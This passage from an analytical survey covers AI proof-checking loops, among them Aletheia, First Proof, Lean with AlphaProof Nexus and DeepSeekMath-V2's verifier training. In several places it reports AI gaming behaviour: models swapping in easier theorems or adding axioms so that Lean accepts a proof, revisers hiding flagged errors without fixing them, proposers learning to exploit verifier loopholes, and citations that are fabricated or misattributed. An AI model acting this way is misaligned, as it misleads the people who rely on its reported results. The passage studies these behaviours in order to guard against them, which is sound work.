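The two sets of results were graded differently. Huang and Yang print every proof in full as evidence but name no outside grader. This difference alone is unlikely to reverse the result. Even if two of the five proofs earned no points, the pipeline would still have 21 points, or 50%.

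It is unclear whether the pipeline or best-of-32 used more computation. The pipeline's shortest successful run needs seven calls: one for the draft, one for the improvement and five for the checks. Most runs probably need many more, and Huang and Yang don't report how many runs they made for each problem. Best-of-32 needs 32 calls to write the solutions and some more to choose among them. The comparison therefore can't show that revising a solution works better than drawing more samples with the same amount of computation. Huang and Yang also don't report how many accepted solutions were wrong.

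In their early experiments, Huang and Yang gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hints to use induction on Problem 1 and analytic geometry on Problem 2. They later removed the hints and still got solutions to both problems, though this took more computation. The final results for all three models were obtained without hints.

GPT-5 came out after the competition, so its training data may have included the problems. Huang and Yang argue that the comparison is still fair because this would raise the baseline too. That holds only if exposure helps a single attempt as much as it helps a loop, and it might help the loop more, since a model that has seen a solution may also be better at checking one. The other two models were available before the competition, so the main result doesn't depend on this argument.

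None of the three models solved Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a grid while leaving some squares uncovered. Gemini 2.5 Pro found an easy arrangement of 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that no arrangement uses fewer. The proof relied on the false assumption that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. The true minimum is smaller, so the proof could not be repaired. A loop that corrects one solution at a time can use all its rounds trying to prove a false claim, which is a reason to start several independent runs.

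MathArena's own test of the pipeline is better evidence. MathArena ran the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among the 434 human participants, while the model alone scored 57.7%, equivalent to 92nd place. The competition took place after the code's release, so Huang and Yang could not have adapted the pipeline to its problems. The test shows that the loop greatly improves on a single attempt. But the pipeline makes many more model calls, so the test does not show that the loop beats other ways of using the same amount of computation.

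### Why self-correction used to fail

In Huang and Yang's pipeline, the model corrects itself without any outside information about whether its solution is right. This worked poorly with earlier models, as Jie Huang and colleagues reported in their 2023 paper *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*.

A simple model shows how revision can lower accuracy. Let p be the share of answers that are correct before revision, r the probability that a revision repairs a wrong answer, and d the probability that it spoils a correct one. After one round, the share of correct answers is

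p′ = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r

so revision helps only if (1 − p)r is greater than pd. Suppose a model repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its correct ones. If it starts at 30% accuracy, it rises to 41%. If it starts at 80%, it falls to 76%, because there are now four times as many correct answers to spoil as wrong ones to repair.

Both probabilities tend to be unfavourable when a model has only its own judgement to rely on. A model that misread a problem may misread it again during the review, which keeps r low. A request to look for mistakes also suggests that there are some, so a model that can't check reliably may change a correct answer, which raises d.

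Outside feedback removes the second risk. If a program compares each answer with the reference answer and stops revision as soon as they match, d is zero and accuracy cannot fall. But a new problem has no reference answer, so an experiment that uses one to decide when to stop will overstate how well a model can correct itself.

Huang and Yang's pipeline has two safeguards against spoiling correct solutions. The model can delete mistaken objections before revising, and revision stops once a solution has passed its checks. Models had also become much better by 2025, and it is difficult to tell how much the safeguards and the better models each contributed without a version of the pipeline that omits the safeguards.

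### Checking without the reasoning trace

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop for research problems. Google DeepMind's system, Aletheia, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, each of which makes several calls to a Gemini model. The loop continues until the verifier approves a solution or the number of attempts reaches a fixed limit. Unlike Huang and Yang's pipeline, Aletheia can search the web, because research problems often depend on published results.

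A reasoning model writes a long trace of intermediate thoughts before it gives its final solution. Feng and colleagues observed that the model can recognise flaws it overlooked while writing if it checks the final solution separately from this trace and is given well-chosen instructions. They offer two possible explanations but don't test which is right. Training may reward the model for guessing or bluffing, since a bluff sometimes produces the right answer. The trace may also give the solution misleading support, because after thousands of tokens in favour of a claim, the claim becomes a likely continuation even if it is false.

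Feng and colleagues compare Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, a system that explores several ideas in parallel. On a benchmark of 30 olympiad-level problems, Aletheia used no tools and human graders gave it 93%. Deep Think, with the same underlying model, scored lower at every amount of computation tested. Feng and colleagues cannot precisely set how much computation Aletheia uses, which varies by problem, but Aletheia was ahead even where Deep Think used more. This comparison is fairer than the one with best-of-32, although it comes from Aletheia's developers.

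Aletheia also returns no answer when its verifier approves none of its solutions. It returned solutions to 29 of the 30 olympiad problems and scored 96% on those. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. Feng and colleagues found this useful in their work with mathematicians, who have limited time to check solutions and may prefer fewer answers if a larger share are correct.

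Without web access, the model often cited papers that do not exist. With web access and extensive training in using search, it mostly cited real papers but sometimes attributed results to them that they don't contain. In one example, it relied on a "classical result" from a 1976 paper by Galambos, but the paper, though real, contains no such result. To catch this kind of error, a verifier has to read the cited paper as well as check the proof line by line.

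### False acceptances on open problems

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. Mathematicians graded the solutions it returned, which makes the results an unusually direct measure of how often a loop accepts wrong solutions.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Solutions returned as potentially correct | 212 |
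| Solutions that mathematicians could grade as correct or incorrect | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Technically correct and answering the intended question | 13 |

The verifier had accepted all of the gradable solutions, but more than two thirds of them were wrong. It may still reject most wrong solutions, because Aletheia returned nothing on another 488 problems. If none of those attempts contained a correct solution, Aletheia failed to find one on 625 problems and returned a wrong solution on 137 of them, or 22%. On open problems, even this rate produces more false acceptances than correct solutions.

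The rate for a single check was probably lower, because a loop gives a wrong solution several chances to pass. If each check accepts a wrong solution 5% of the time, with independent errors, and the reviser submits five wrong versions, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. Requiring several clean checks lowers the risk for each version, but each further round of revision raises the overall risk. A reviser may also remove the signs of an error that the verifier flagged without fixing the error itself.

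Of the 63 technically correct solutions, 50 answered a question that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Feng and colleagues report that when a problem is ambiguous, the model tends to answer the easiest interpretation. The verifier can approve such a solution because every step is valid. A proof assistant would not catch this either, since it checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement, not whether that statement has the intended meaning.

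Aletheia found five of the 13 meaningful solutions in the literature and independently worked out four others that had already been published. The remaining four appeared to be new, with two complete solutions and two partial ones. Feng and colleagues' experts judged that none of these four was enough for a research paper on its own. The run took about a week. The first round of human screening lasted until December 21, and specialists then examined the solutions that were left. The model was considerably weaker than the one Google had in January 2026, so the error rate may have fallen since.

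Feng and colleagues tested whether the loop was necessary by giving the 13 problems to Deep Think, which used the same underlying model. It solved eight of them with about twice the average computation. This comparison favours Aletheia because the 13 problems are the ones it had already solved. They exclude any problem that only Deep Think could solve, and Aletheia might miss some of them in a second run. A fair test would run both systems again on a random sample of the 700.

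Four of Deep Think's five failures were on problems where Aletheia had found an existing solution in the literature. Deep Think solved seven of the other eight problems. Feng and colleagues don't specify whether Deep Think could search the web in this rerun. If it couldn't, most of the difference may come from search rather than from the cycle of checking and revising.

In a similar rerun on the prompts behind five research papers, Deep Think used about the same total computation as Aletheia. It essentially reproduced Aletheia's contribution to three of the papers, in one case with a weaker bound, but failed on the most important prompts for the other two. These prompts also came from Aletheia's successes, so they have the same bias.

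First Proof, a project by academic mathematicians to test AI systems on research problems, provided a less selective test in February 2026. It published ten problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions were not online. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia twice, with a different base model each time. Both runs returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing on the other four. For each of the six problems, most of the experts consulted judged at least one of the two solutions correct, though only five of seven accepted the better solution to Problem 8.

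The headline result of six out of ten counts the problems solved by at least one of two runs. One run solved four and the other five, and experts had to identify the correct solution where the runs differed. Three of the 12 returned solutions failed: one misinterpreted the problem, one contained a critical flaw and one was inadequate. That is a lower error rate than in the Erdős sweep, perhaps because the models were stronger and every problem was known to have a solution of manageable length.

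By comparison, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved two of the ten problems without a special system in the organisers' own tests, but the budgets were far from equal. On Problem 7, Aletheia used roughly ten times as much computation as on any earlier problem. OpenAI also submitted solutions from an internal model, and Feng and colleagues understand that experts regard five of them as correct. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* states that the company used an exchange with ChatGPT for verification. It also states that people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems, which made those people part of the verifier.

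*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) later used the flawed solution to Problem 7 to test another verifier. The solution contains two proofs, and the second relies on the first, which has a well-hidden error about multiplicity. GPT-5.4 has difficulty refuting this error precisely. It may instead object to an assumption that specialists take for granted, or to a consequence of the error in the second proof. Any of these objections is enough to reject the solution, but in a revision loop the wrong one sends the reviser to the wrong part of the solution.

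### Correct critiques that go unused

Even an accurate error report is useless if the revision doesn't use it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 4,181 olympiad-level problems with checkable final answers, using GPT-OSS-120B in every role.

One of Yang and colleagues' systems is a pipeline with a planner, an executor that writes the answer, and a reviewer that approves it or sends it back. In the other, which they call broadcast, three agents take turns discussing a shared answer and submit it only when all three approve. In both systems, an evaluator grades the submitted answer, and the agents may try again if it fails. Yang and colleagues used the evaluator's verdicts to determine which earlier critiques had been useful.

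| Measure | Pipeline with a reviewer | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers left unchanged after a false warning | 92% | 71% |

The pipeline's reviewer was more precise, but the executor usually kept its answer. In one case the reviewer supplied the corrected final answer, and the pipeline still submitted the old one. When the first answer was wrong, the pipeline repaired it 11.0% of the time, compared with 25.7% for Broadcast, and neglected the available critique 48.8% of the time, compared with 26.2% for Broadcast.

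The last row of the table shows the downside of following critiques more readily. A system that acts on every critique has a higher r but also a higher d. This trade-off is more likely to be worthwhile on hard problems, where many first answers are wrong. Broadcast was more accurate overall, and its advantage grew with difficulty. On difficulty levels six to nine, it scored about 14 to 20 percentage points higher than a single agent that could also retry after feedback, and the pipeline scored about 10 to 16 points higher. On the two easiest levels, neither beat the single agent by more than about two points. A reviewer therefore still helped considerably, even though the executor ignored most of its useful advice.

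Yang and colleagues also changed how the executor received critiques. When they required the executor to acknowledge each critique explicitly, the share of useful critiques that changed the answer fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and the pipeline's final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could comply by mentioning the critique without acting on it. When they placed the critique directly in the text the executor was working from, final accuracy rose to 86.3%.

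That last result only partly supports their explanation. The version with the critique in the working text was more accurate than the original pipeline, yet it changed its answers after only 22.7% of useful critiques, compared with 33.6% for the original. Something other than the response to critiques must have contributed to its accuracy. The two main systems also differ in several ways, including what each agent can see and who must approve an answer. In a smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 models, the pipeline again had the more precise reviewer and responded less to useful critiques, but the accuracy ranking changed.

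Huang and Yang's pipeline is less exposed to this problem. Its correction step exists only to respond to the bug report, and a solution with an unresolved critical error must be verified again. If the model ignores a correct objection, this usually leads to another round, provided that the verifier raises the objection again.

### Whether loops still help the strongest models

An external loop might add less than it did in 2025, because recent models already check their work as they write, and some, such as DeepSeekMath-V2, are trained specifically to refine proofs. The most relevant evidence comes from the later rounds of First Proof, which compared single models with "harnesses", the organisers' term for software that splits a problem into steps, checks the work and calls one or more models many times.

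In June, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four systems on ten unpublished research problems for *First Proof Second Batch*. They ran every system themselves, and two or three expert referees graded each anonymised solution. The systems included GPT-5.5 Pro, queried once per problem, and ProofCouncil, a harness by a team from ETH Zürich and Aarhus University that mainly uses the same model. The third round, in October, tested GPT-6 Astra and an updated ProofCouncil on new problems. The table is based on First Proof's press release (2026), which gives October's results and the improvement since June.

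| Round | Single model | Cost | ProofCouncil | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 5 of 10 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $3,200 |
| October 2026 | 7 of 10 | $36 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |

The June figures depend on how one counts. *ProofCouncil* (2026), the team's own paper, reports that the harness solved six of the nine problems analysed and the single model solved four. It leaves out Problem 10; the two counts would agree if both systems solved that problem. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives "six or seven". The harness is ahead by two problems on either count.

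The lead of two problems in each round suggests that a harness can still improve on a very strong model. But with only ten problems per round, the lead could easily be larger or smaller on another set. The selection of problems may also have helped the harness in June. Before the test, the organisers tried each problem on several strong models, including the regular version of GPT-5.5, and none of them solved any of the final ten. This removed problems that a related model can solve with a single query, where a harness has the least to add.

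A harness can also inherit the errors of its base model. On Problem 3 in June, GPT-5.5 Pro relied on two lemmas and cited sources that do not contain them. A harness from the University of California, Los Angeles, built on the same model, relied on very similar lemmas and also cited sources that don't appear to contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the harness's lemmas and rejected both solutions. The harness cost $637 to run on the problem, while the single GPT-5.5 Pro query cost $16. ProofCouncil cost $712 and took a different approach, which the referees judged correct and novel.

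Long procedures also bring technical failures. ProofCouncil submitted nothing on Problem 6 in June because calls to OpenAI's servers repeatedly timed out. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a less visible failure in a proof search with three verifiers. Two found real flaws in a proof, but the call to the third failed, and the software recorded the failed call as a rejection. The stored result looked the same as a unanimous rejection on mathematical grounds. The proof was wrong anyway, but the same fault could block a correct one, and a failed call gives the reviser no error report to work from.

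The October results vary much more between harnesses than between rounds. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a harness called MerLean solved four problems, three fewer than GPT-6 Astra alone, although it was built on Astra and a second OpenAI model. Siege, Anthropic's system based on Claude Opus 5.5, declined all but five problems and solved three of those. The scoring deducted points for wrong answers, so the number of solved problems alone understates the value of a system that declines problems it would get wrong.

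Checking and revising account for only part of ProofCouncil's lead. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among ProofCouncil's components, including GPT-6 Astra Pro, a different version of Astra from the one tested alone. Different models may contribute different ideas and catch different errors, which a loop built on a single model can't do. The harness also improved the citations, which referees found adequate in seven of ten solutions, compared with four of ten for Astra alone.

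ProofCouncil also cost $1,888 in October, about 52 times as much as the single queries. The same money would pay for about 52 attempts by GPT-6 Astra at each problem. Even if Astra had only a 5% chance per attempt of solving a problem it missed, 52 independent attempts would include a correct solution 93% of the time. A verifier would then have to find it among dozens of wrong ones. First Proof did not test this alternative, so the October results can't show whether the extra money is better spent on revising solutions or on sampling many and selecting among them.

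## Proof assistants as verifiers

A language model acting as a verifier will sometimes accept a wrong proof, however strict its instructions. A proof assistant almost eliminates such errors, but the proposer has to write every step in a formal language, and people have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant.

### One cycle with Lean

Lean, the proof assistant used in most of this work, is a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. A proof is usually a list of tactics, which are commands that each perform one reasoning step. The compiler runs the tactics in order and tracks the goals, which are the claims still to be proved. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

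The first two lines below state the chest problem as a theorem, with r rubies and e emeralds. The last two are a model's first attempt at a proof.

```
theorem chest (r e : Nat) (hr : r + 35 = 175) (he : e = 2 * r) :
    175 + r + e = 595 := by
  have h : e = 245 := by omega
  omega
```

The assumption `hr` fixes the number of rubies, and `he` sets the number of emeralds to twice that. The tactic `omega` proves simple facts about whole numbers. The attempt repeats the earlier mistake of 245 emeralds, so the compiler reports an error at line 3, where `omega` could not prove `e = 245`. The model receives this message, rereads `he` and changes 245 to 280. The compiler then accepts the proof and the loop ends.

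A compiler error always identifies a step that failed, but it doesn't always show why. The claim may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the chosen tactic to prove.

Longer proofs start as sketches, in which the model writes "sorry" wherever a proof is missing. Lean accepts this temporarily, so the gaps can be filled later. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from problem 125 on the Erdős list. Take all sums of two numbers, the first with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second with only those digits in base 4. The problem is to determine whether these sums make up a positive share of the whole numbers, in a sense defined below. The model started from the guess that they don't and wrote a sketch with four gaps. AlphaProof, an older Google DeepMind system trained to prove theorems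 in Lean, filled three of them in ten minutes. The model treated the fourth as too large for one step and split it into smaller lemmas. After a few more edits, AlphaProof filled all the remaining gaps.

### What acceptance guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof without gaps, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. This guarantee depends on the part of Lean that Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. A buggy tactic or a language model may have produced the proof, but that doesn't matter as long as the kernel checks it correctly. Lean has had bugs too, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

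A file can compile without proving the intended theorem. It may contain a "sorry" or a convenient new axiom, or the model may have replaced the theorem with an easier one. Tsoukalas and colleagues let the model edit only marked parts of the file, then run SafeVerify. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, SafeVerify takes two compiled files and checks whether the second implements the theorems in the first. It also rejects axioms not on the permitted list.

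With these safeguards, practically no wrong proofs pass. An accepted proof is therefore almost certain to be correct, even if the proposer rarely succeeds. A proposer that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts is still useful, because the failed attempts cost money but don't mislead anyone. Further rounds of revision also add practically no risk of accepting a wrong proof.

Lean rejects even a correct argument if the model fails to express it in full detail. Supplying that detail is harder in fields where Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, lacks the necessary definitions and theorems. Tsoukalas and colleagues had most of their successes in areas such as combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where the library is mature and problems often split into manageable parts.

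### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean caught the mistake about the emeralds only because the theorem stated the problem correctly. If the model had written e + 35 = 2 * r as the assumption and 560 as the total, Lean would have accepted the proof. Contradictory assumptions, such as r = 40 and r + 35 = 175, are worse because Lean would then accept a proof of any total.

Even rare mistakes in formal statements matter when the intended problems are hard. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 formal statements are flawed, and the flaws make half of those 50 easy to prove. An agent that proves these 25 and 2.5% of the other 950 returns 25 proofs of flawed statements and about 24 of intended ones. The search for proofs therefore disproportionately finds flawed statements. Aletheia's verifier had the same problem in ordinary language when it passed correct answers to questions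 that Erdős had not meant to ask.

In one real case, problem 125 was originally worded in terms of the "density" of a set. The agent first found a proof using natural density, which is the limit of the share of whole numbers up to N that are in the set as N grows. This share may never settle on a limit. The lower density is the smallest value it keeps coming close to, and the upper density is the largest. After the agent's proof exposed the ambiguity, the wording was changed to "lower density", and the agent solved that version as well. The same happened with the first part of problem 741, where the wording was corrected to "upper density".

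The most direct check is for an expert to compare the formal statement with the original, which is much less work than reading the proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues did this after each Erdős problem the agent solved. For conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), where Gemini wrote the formal statements, they added an automatic test. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition of the sequence produced the first few terms listed in the encyclopedia. This test would catch a definition that is off by one, but could miss one that goes wrong only later in the sequence.

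Sometimes only the person who posed a problem can settle what it means. One of mathematician Ben Green's open problems asks whether two classes of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search suggested a counterexample for that version, and the agent proved that the counterexample is valid.

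### AlphaProof Nexus and its four designs

Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a framework called AlphaProof Nexus and compared four agents within it. In the basic agent, several copies of the proposer work without access to one another's attempts. Each copy runs through a series of episodes in which Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the proof and Lean compiles it after every edit. If gaps remain at the end of an episode, the model adds a comment on what it has learned, and the next episode starts from that file. If the file fails the final checks, the copy returns to the previous version. All copies stop once one has a complete proof.

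A second agent can also send gaps to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. A disproof shows that the model's plan depends on a false claim, so the model can stop working on that gap.

The third agent lets the copies build on one another's sketches. Lean is of little help in choosing which sketch to continue, because an almost finished proof and a hopeless one both count as incomplete. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks seven sketches at a time by how clear, plausible and novel they are. The system converts these rankings into Elo ratings like those of chess players, keeps the 64 highest-rated sketches and continues the one with the highest value of

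score = q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1)

where q is the sketch's rating on a scale from 0 to 1, V is the number of times the system has picked any of these sketches, and v is the number of times it has picked this one. After 400 picks, an untried sketch gets a bonus of 4, while one picked 39 times gets 0.1. This keeps the search from settling on one favourite. A language model is thus a verifier here too, but its mistakes only waste effort, since Lean still decides whether a proof is complete.

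The full agent combines both additions.

| Agent | Calls AlphaProof | Shares sketches | Later test, per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | No | 100 attempts by one copy |
| With AlphaProof | Yes | No | 100 attempts by one copy |
| Evolutionary | No | Yes | 10 attempts by ten copies |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 10 attempts by ten copies |

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problems that had a formal statement in a public collection, with a limit of 3,000 episodes each. It solved nine (2.5%), counting the two parts of problem 12 and of problem 741 separately, so the nine results belong to seven numbered entries. Two of the nine are variants of the listed problem, and one of those is a generalisation that Erdős never posed. Both parts of problem 12 had been open since 1970. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from the OEIS, counting only those that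 a manual review found to be correctly formalised and previously unproven.

The problems and models differ too much from those in Aletheia's sweep of Erdős problems to rank the results. The work left to people differs more clearly, because mathematicians had to find Aletheia's correct proofs among a larger number of flawed ones.

Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, plus about $60 for AlphaProof. These figures exclude the 344 problems the agent failed to solve. If every problem had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. The actual average may well be higher, because failed searches ran to the limit.

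### Whether the elaborate design was necessary

After the sweep, Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the nine solved problems to the other agents, and the basic agent solved all nine. On problems 125 and 138, the full agent cost between a fifth and a half as much as the two agents without shared sketches. On the other problems, it cost about twice as much. Access to AlphaProof alone made little difference on four of the six problems in the main comparison and saved money on the other two.

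The underlying model mattered more than how the copies were organised. The basic agent solved none of the problems when it used the smaller models Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and AlphaProof on its own also solved none. When Tsoukalas and colleagues planned the sweep, they chose the full agent because simple loops were then weak on competition problems. They attribute the basic agent's later success to better language models and the compiler's feedback, and they expect the full agent's advantage may shrink further.

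The basic agent's result is strong because the choice of problems favored the full agent. The full agent had solved all nine, and any problems that only the basic agent could solve were left out. But the test doesn't show that the basic agent would have solved the same nine in a sweep of its own, because it had 100 attempts at each problem and the problems were already known to be within reach. In a sweep, most of the money also goes to problems that the agent never solves, so savings on the solved ones barely reduce the total cost.

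Designs with many agents usually combine reliable feedback with shared work, and the comparison separates the two. Copies that never communicate can find hard proofs if each gets reliable feedback. Sharing work seems to help mainly on the hardest problems, though only two problems support this. Both findings depend on Lean, since without it there would be no reliable way to tell which copies had succeeded.

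### Writing the proof in words first

AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean throughout the search. Le Duc and Liberti's protocol uses Lean only after the prover and verifier have settled on a proof in ordinary language. The prover itself then translates the proof into Lean. If either the human check of the statement or Lean's check of the proof fails, the protocol rejects the proof rather than revising it in response to the errors Lean reports.

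Le Duc and Liberti note that if the human and Lean make no mistakes, the Lean proof is a valid proof of the original theorem. The proof in ordinary language may still be wrong, because the human compares only its premises and conclusion with the Lean version. A faulty argument could become a sound formal proof by luck or because the model repaired it.

The protocol also shows that formalisation can take a lot of work. Le Duc and Liberti announced solutions to five of the six 2025 IMO problems and to almost a third of 66 conjectures in number theory. When they published these results in November 2025, formalisation was taking much longer than they had expected, which is why they included a warning about the proofs.

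Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026) automated the translation in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*. Their first agent, Rethlas, is a proposer-verifier loop in ordinary language, with GPT-5.4 in both roles. It can search about 13.6 million mathematical statements from research papers. The verifier uses the same search to check that a cited theorem exists, that it applies and that its terms mean the same thing in both papers. These checks address misattributed results, which were a problem in Aletheia. Once the verifier accepts a proof, a second agent, Archon, breaks it into smaller tasks and writes it in Lean.

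The two agents resolved a problem in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014, with essentially no human involvement. Rethlas found a key result by Jensen through its search engine, and Archon filled non-trivial gaps both in the written proof and in the papers it cited. The Lean version passed Comparator, a tool that checks a proof against a given statement. Archon's additions show that Rethlas's verifier had accepted an incomplete proof. Whether this counts as a false acceptance depends on how much detail one expects, but a journal referee might have accepted the same gaps.

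Evidence that Rethlas improves on its base model is thin. Ju and colleagues report that it found a proof for a question about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 Pro, used through its web interface, gave a completely incorrect one. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that Rethlas ran on GPT-5.5 and took 44 minutes. The comparison covers only one problem, and the two systems did not have matched budgets. Formalisation remains optional in practice. Jiang, Li and colleagues published Rethlas's solutions to a further set of problems in *On some open problems in commutative algebra resolved by Rethlas* (2026) after human experts had verified the proofs.

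A pipeline can also start from a finished paper. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that translated seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems into about 27,000 lines of Lean. The paper on problem 1051, one of the problems Aletheia had solved, took 8,513 of those lines. Aristotle, a commercial agent for Lean, failed on both papers after tens of hours. The LeanMarathon system received the formal target statements in a separate file, so the result tests its ability to translate proofs but not its ability to choose the right statements.

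### A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of a proof assistant on AI-assisted mathematics came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a simple known family, have real part 1/2. The zeta function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no ordinary paper.

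The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint statement, endorsed by the Mathlib Initiative and the non-profit organisation that develops Lean. They used Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

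Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his own checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), all 175,187 modules compiled and passed Lean's kernel, and the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent checkers also accepted the full export. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com, adds that a second pass over the full export by Lean's kernel and an end-to-end check were still running on November 22.

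The formal statement was unusually easy to trust because Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the year before. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this definition. Nobody could have adjusted the definition to suit the proof, and specialists had been able to inspect it for more than a year. The library also contains a proof of a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not for the broader classes of L-functions to which the conjecture extends.

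The checks establish that the theorem is true but don't give mathematicians an argument they can follow. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner at Oxford, was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

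## Training a proposer and a verifier together

A proof assistant can check only proofs written in a formal language, but mathematicians write nearly all of theirs in ordinary language. For those proofs, the verifier is usually another language model. It can filter or correct solutions, and its scores can also be used to train the proposer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. If the reward comes from a verifier, the proposer learns to write whatever the verifier scores highly, even where the verifier is wrong.

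### Why correct final answers don't teach sound proofs

Developers usually train models for mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, which a program can check. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each solution's reward r counts only in comparison with the others:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

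Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. On the chest problem, suppose two of four solutions reach 595 and two reach 560. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. But one of the solutions that reach 595 might add 35 instead of subtracting it, which gives 210 rubies, and then not double this number for the emeralds. The two mistakes cancel out, so the total is still 175 + 210 + 210 = 595 and the solution gets the same advantage as one with sound reasoning.

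In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) name this as one of two basic limits of rewarding final answers. The other is that many proof problems have no final answer to check. They also observe that models trained this way often call a proof valid despite obvious flaws.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured how little a model learns about reasons when only its verdict is rewarded, although not in mathematics. They had a 4-billion-parameter model explain why a computer's access policy allows or blocks a request. A program can work out exactly which features of the request determine the decision, so it can score the model's reasons as well as its verdict. When only the verdict earned a reward, the model soon got every verdict right. All the solutions in a group then had the same reward and an advantage of zero, so the model learned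 nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The score for its reasons went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. When the reasons themselves earned the reward, the score rose to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

### How DeepSeekMath-V2 trains its verifier

Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model both to write proofs in ordinary language and to check them. They began with the verifier. They collected 17,503 problems from olympiads and similar contests, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, one with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details scores 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a critical gap scores 0. A proof that cites a published theorem must also prove that theorem.

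The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds, and ends with a score s′. If the experts' score is s, its reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided that its output has the required format. For a proof that the experts scored 0, a verifier earns 1 for a score of 0, half that for a score of 0.5, and nothing for a score of 1.

This reward has a loophole because it depends on the score and not on the issues. If the experts gave a 0 to the chest problem solution that arrives at 245 emeralds, a verifier that objects to the emerald count and scores the solution 0 would earn the full reward, but so would one that scores it 0 while objecting to the correct line "175 − 35 = 140 rubies". The second verifier would be useless in a revision loop because its report would send the proposer to change a correct line.

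To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts read the verifier's analyses and scored how well each one held up, again with 0, 0.5 or 1. A meta-verifier learned from these scores to judge whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. The verifier's reward then became

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

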